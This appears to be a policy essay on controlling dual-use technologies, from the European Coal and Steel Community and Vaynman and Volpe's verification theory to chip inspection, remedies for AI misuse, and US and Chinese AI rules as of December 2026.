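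It did not last long, because the United States wanted a strong West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union. Poelmans's *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC* explains that the French planner Jean Monnet expected the Americans to raise or abolish the steel limits at a conference in London on 10 May 1950, and did not want France to arrive without a proposal of its own. On 9 May the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and Germany place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other countries could join. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* (1950) says this would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

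The main difference from the Ruhr Authority was that France would accept the same controls as Germany. Six countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) signed the treaty in April 1951, and the Ruhr Authority closed the following year.

CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) shows how the High Authority was supposed to work. It had nine members, no more than two from any one country. The governments chose eight of them, and those eight elected the ninth. Members served for six years, took decisions by majority vote and could not accept instructions from any government. They could have no financial interest in coal or steel during their term or for three years afterwards. Their powers covered most of what a steel company does:

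- **Information.** The High Authority could demand figures from companies and check them. A company that lied or refused risked a fine of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover, plus a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.
- **Investment.** It could require companies to submit their plans in advance. If a plan depended on illegal subsidies, it could forbid the company to use anyone's money but its own.
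- **Production.** If demand collapsed, it could set quotas, provided the national ministers on the Council agreed. In a serious shortage the ministers could share out coal and steel by unanimous vote, and if they failed to agree, the High Authority did so itself.
- **Competition.** Companies could not form cartels, and needed permission to merge.

A levy on coal and steel production paid for all this, so the High Authority did not have to ask governments for money each year. The levy was normally no more than 1 per cent of the production's value. Companies and governments could appeal to a new court, and an assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote.

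A government preparing for a long war would have had to enlarge its steelworks and divert steel from its usual customers, and the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community was well placed to notice both. But it had no say over what customers made from the steel, and no police to send against a government that defied it. The treaty gave earlier warning of rearmament and made it much harder to hide, but the Schuman Declaration exaggerated in saying that war between France and Germany would become "materially impossible".

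### Did shared control keep the peace?

In practice, governments often ignored the rules. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) calls the Community "mainly a paper tiger". France kept controlling domestic steel prices, which the treaty forbade. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most companies were breaking its price rules, and tried to legalize deviations of up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian steelmakers objected, and the court ruled against the High Authority. When coal sales slumped at the end of the 1950s, the High Authority asked for emergency powers, and France, West Germany and Italy refused. Compulsory quotas required a "manifest crisis", which national ministers did not declare until 1981, when they wanted help closing unprofitable steelworks. The treaty expired in 2002.

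The Community also did not keep German industry small. On Poelmans's figures, West Germany made 46.8 per cent of the Community's 59.8 million tons of steel in 1957. Its share was about 28 million tons, nearly five times what the Allies had allowed all of Germany in 1946. The biggest German steel companies, which the Allies had broken up after the war, merged again, and by 1969 the Thyssen group alone made 11.4 per cent of the Community's steel.

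The six countries stayed at peace while one of them rebuilt its steel industry and most of them broke the rules, so tight control of steel can't explain the peace. Other changes after 1945 probably mattered more. Germany was divided and full of foreign troops. West Germany was a democracy, and in 1955 it joined NATO, the American-led alliance. Both halves of Europe feared a nuclear war. Any of these would have made another Franco-German war very unlikely, even without the High Authority.

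The Community may still have helped by settling the quarrel between France and Germany over heavy industry. France had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to extract reparations, and after 1945 it again wanted some control over the region's coal. The historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, faults the Community's economic record but credits the Schuman Plan with ending the contest to dominate heavy industry. Alter and Steinberg also think the Community's assurance that Germany would not dominate the continent again remained politically important. Poelmans gives most credit to the new political setting, in which West Germany had regained its independence inside a European structure. These explanations are compatible, since France could accept a strong German steel industry once it had a say in it, even if it seldom used that influence.

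When West Germany rearmed, its allies controlled weapons instead of steel. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and accepted limits on several other types, such as large warships, which inspectors can recognize.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a general theory of such cases in 2023. They argue that two other properties of a technology matter more than whether it is dual-use in determining if governments can agree to limit it, since almost every military technology is related to some civilian one.

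*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from different factories, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Slow conversion gives observers time to notice. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, governments need a lot of information to be sure that nobody is cheating.

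*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. It determines how much harm inspections could do. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but those at a drone factory might learn the weak points of many military drones, pick up trade secrets, and find out which factories to bomb in a war.

Governments therefore need enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes them to attack. Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some of these technologies changed character over time, so the two researchers studied 29 episodes and sorted them into four groups.

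| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, early spacecraft | Modest prospects, with limited inspections or none. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology and chemical weapons | "Dead zone". 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, spacecraft from 1970 |

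Governments can limit technologies that have many uses. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers without any inspections. Heavy guns and thick armour made a battleship hard to mistake for a merchant ship, so each navy could rely on its own spies to monitor the others. Nuclear technology needed inspections because a plant's purpose is hard to judge from outside. Governments could tolerate IAEA inspectors because the plants are separate from their armed forces.

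The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for about two decades.

Theories like this are easy to fit to history, and some of the evidence is thin. The most favourable group has only two episodes, both from the Cold War. In several other cases, such as early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, governments had little interest in an agreement, so the failure to reach one isn't evidence for or against the theory. Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that technology is only one influence among many.

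They also left out the means of production, so they did not test their theory on steel. Steel would surely belong in the dead zone, since it is used so widely and looks the same whether its purpose is civilian or military. But six governments gave the High Authority the right to inspect their steel companies' books. They could accept this scrutiny because they had largely stopped regarding one another as enemies, and they wanted a common market as well as security. This suggests a way out of the dead zone, but it does not help rivals who still expect to fight each other.

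### Missiles and space rockets

The best evidence for the theory comes from long-range rockets, because military rockets became easier to distinguish from civilian ones while the two rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, the Soviet space programme and missile force shared launch sites and boosters, such as the R-7. American officials thought they knew where the main Soviet launch sites were, but could not be sure which rockets were weapons. They asked to inspect both missile and space sites, the Soviet government refused, and the talks failed.

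By the early 1970s, space launchers and military missiles had diverged. Launchers had grown larger to lift heavier loads, still burned liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites surrounded by equipment. The armed forces were putting their missiles in hardened underground silos at isolated bases. In a 1971 assessment, American intelligence analysts could tell the two apart with little difficulty. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles in the SALT treaties of 1972 and 1979.

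Other possible explanations are that reconnaissance satellites had improved, and that the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers and so had less to lose from a freeze. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the 1971 assessment attributed the change to the rockets rather than to better cameras. That is a fair point, but the cameras were still needed to see the difference.

In the 1960s observers could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons fairly easily. This became harder in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union developed craft that could manoeuvre close to a satellite and dock with it, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but could not find an acceptable way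 to prove it. A 1984 report to Congress rejected a comprehensive ban partly because inspections could reveal too much about other American spacecraft.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second SALT treaty in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Poor relations alone therefore cannot explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other didn't. Diplomatic history offers few closer comparisons, though this one is imperfect because satellites and missiles mattered to the two sides in different ways.

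The theory also gives some hope of controlling technologies that are not yet in wide use. Uranium in the blanket of an ordinary fusion plant would have no innocent explanation, and fusion plants would have few links to a country's armed forces. A rule against moving asteroids too close to the earth should be easy to check with telescopes, at least while there are few asteroid tugs. Small drones look much harder to control, because the racing and military versions share nearly all their parts.

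### Are chips easier to inspect than models?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies their scheme to AI in more detail. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, agrees that general-purpose models are widely used and hard to distinguish, but argues that the difficulty varies from one part of an AI system to another.

| Part of the system | How easy to distinguish, in Hickey's judgement |
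|---|---|
| Algorithms, including the finished model's parameters | Very low |
| Training data | Low |
| Computing power | Low to medium |
| Software built around the model | Medium |
| Military hardware that the model controls | High |

Computing power is easier to control than algorithms because it depends on physical objects. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print very fine patterns. Only ASML makes these machines, and it has few customers, so Hickey suggests tracking them much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. A large training run is also hard to hide. Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, and the chips and their cooling would have drawn more than 20 megawatts. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding such a training run, but almost no chance of finding every copy of the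 finished model, because each copy needs only a server or two.

Once inspectors are inside a data centre, they need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips have done forbidden work, and each keeps a record that its owner can't alter. The chance of finding at least one offender among n randomly chosen chips is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 chips, the chance is 95 per cent, whether the building holds 30,000 chips or a million. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The scheme would need tamper-resistant hardware and a reliable count of the chips. Inspectors who don't know how many chips a country has made can't be sure they have seen them all, and the same problem arises with Iran's centrifuges.

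Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has very few civilian uses, so a high enrichment reading is a warning. Computing power has no equivalent measure, because the same chips can be used to model the climate or plan a bombing campaign. Hickey hoped that military systems would mostly use older, sturdier chips than civilian ones. That may be true of missiles, but military planning and weapons research can run in an ordinary data centre.

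Inspectors can learn more about what a model does by testing it. Hickey proposes a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments would test one another's models for dangerous abilities and share the results without handing over the models. But a government could retrain a model the day after the test, whereas inspectors who count a missile can return and find the same one. A government could also submit one model for testing and use another.

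Chips are easier to inspect than models. Counting them could support a limit on the size of training runs, which a rival could check without reading any military secrets, but it could not support a ban on military AI. To restrict military AI, Hickey recommends limits on particular weapons, citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but did not restrict knowledge of how to build them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest going further and making rules about behaviour, such as attacks on certain targets, because other countries can see the effects without inspecting anything, though they can respond only after the damage is done.

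### Four remedies and what they cost

People who worry about dual-use AI disagree about whether to restrict access to it or prepare for its misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for restriction. They want governments to track advanced chips, help companies guard the parameters of their models, and keep both from terrorists and hostile states, much as governments guard fissile material. They also expect rival powers to deter one another from racing for dominance, because each could sabotage the others' AI projects, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres.

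Restriction delays the spread of a technology, but for how long depends on how fast the technology gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $170 million today would cost about $6 million in three years and $700,000 in five. Controls that stop all but the richest groups this year would by then have to stop thousands of universities and companies. Restriction also burdens innocent users, as the steel limits did in Germany, and gives great power to the few who still have access. Sabotage carries the further risk that a government whose data centres are under attack will retaliate before it knows whether the attacker intends to stop there.

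Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that attempts to restrict it to a few organisations will fail and make the world more fragile. They recommend putting defences at the points attackers would target. Email providers can filter fraudulent messages whoever writes them, and software companies can use AI to find flaws in their products before attackers do.

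This approach fits software well, but somebody has to pay for defences nearly everywhere before most people have seen a need for them. Even in software, a favourable case, the PHP flaws were repaired slowly. Resilience to an engineered disease would mean better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and vaccine factories on standby, which would also be useful in natural epidemics. But if these defences are unfinished when an attack comes, the harm could be far worse than that from a wave of computer break-ins. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on AI spreading slowly. In an intelligence explosion, societies would have much less time to adapt than they had with electricity.

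*Differential technological development*, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, with the aim of changing the order in which they arrive. If a new kind of weapon would appear in ten years and a defence against it in twenty, the world would be exposed for ten years. Delaying the weapon by two years and bringing the defence forward by three would cut this to five. Sagan and Ostro followed the same principle when they advised building telescopes before asteroid deflection systems.

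The main drawback of favouring protective research over dangerous research is that people often have to choose before anyone knows what the research will lead to. Many protective technologies are also dual-use, including asteroid surveys and tools that find software flaws. The safest choices protect people without giving attackers much useful information, such as cleaner indoor air. Funding can speed these up without a treaty, whereas slowing dangerous research usually requires rivals to cooperate.

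Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world go much further. To stop individuals from using an easily made weapon of mass destruction, he considers a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He also considers a global authority that could overrule governments to stop them from fighting or racing one another.

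The system would have worse drawbacks than its financial cost. Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, is planning mass murder, and the software catches 99 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people each year. It would flag 792 plotters and 8 million innocent people, or about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. The officers would have to investigate them all, and whoever ran the system could use it against political opponents. Bostrom recognizes the danger of tyranny and does not recommend building the system now. He argues for developing the ability to turn it on quickly if a black ball appears, but building that ability would already create much of that risk.

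Each of these remedies suits only some technologies. Restriction makes most sense where an attacker needs something scarce and physical, such as enriched uranium or, for now, many thousands of advanced chips. Resilience suits software, where fixes are easy to copy. Biology probably needs both, because the materials are only moderately hard to get and the defences are slow. Universal surveillance would be worth considering only if everything else had failed against a weapon that almost anyone could make, and no such weapon is known to exist.

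### The rules for AI in December 2026

The United States has moved towards restricting advanced AI models, although no law clearly provides for this. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to require licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

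The order against Anthropic shows that a government can quickly control a model that one company keeps on its own computers. The order could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Because the government acted through a law meant for something else, outsiders also can't easily tell what a company must do to avoid such an order. The government would not publish details of the voluntary framework either, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

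*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress that would set clearer rules. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
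| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some unintended harm, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the kind of inspection the IAEA carries out. It avoids the worst of the disclosure problem because the inspectors would work for the companies' own government rather than for a rival. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If sales of AI computing power keep doubling every nine months, they will have quadrupled by then.

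A national law also does nothing about other countries' models, and the United States has barely begun to reach agreement with China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese side said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

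The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Such an agreement would be very hard to verify, since nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it. An incident channel requires much less, because neither country has to admit inspectors or reveal how its models work. Both would also want to know quickly if an attack that seemed to come from the other was really an AI system out of control.
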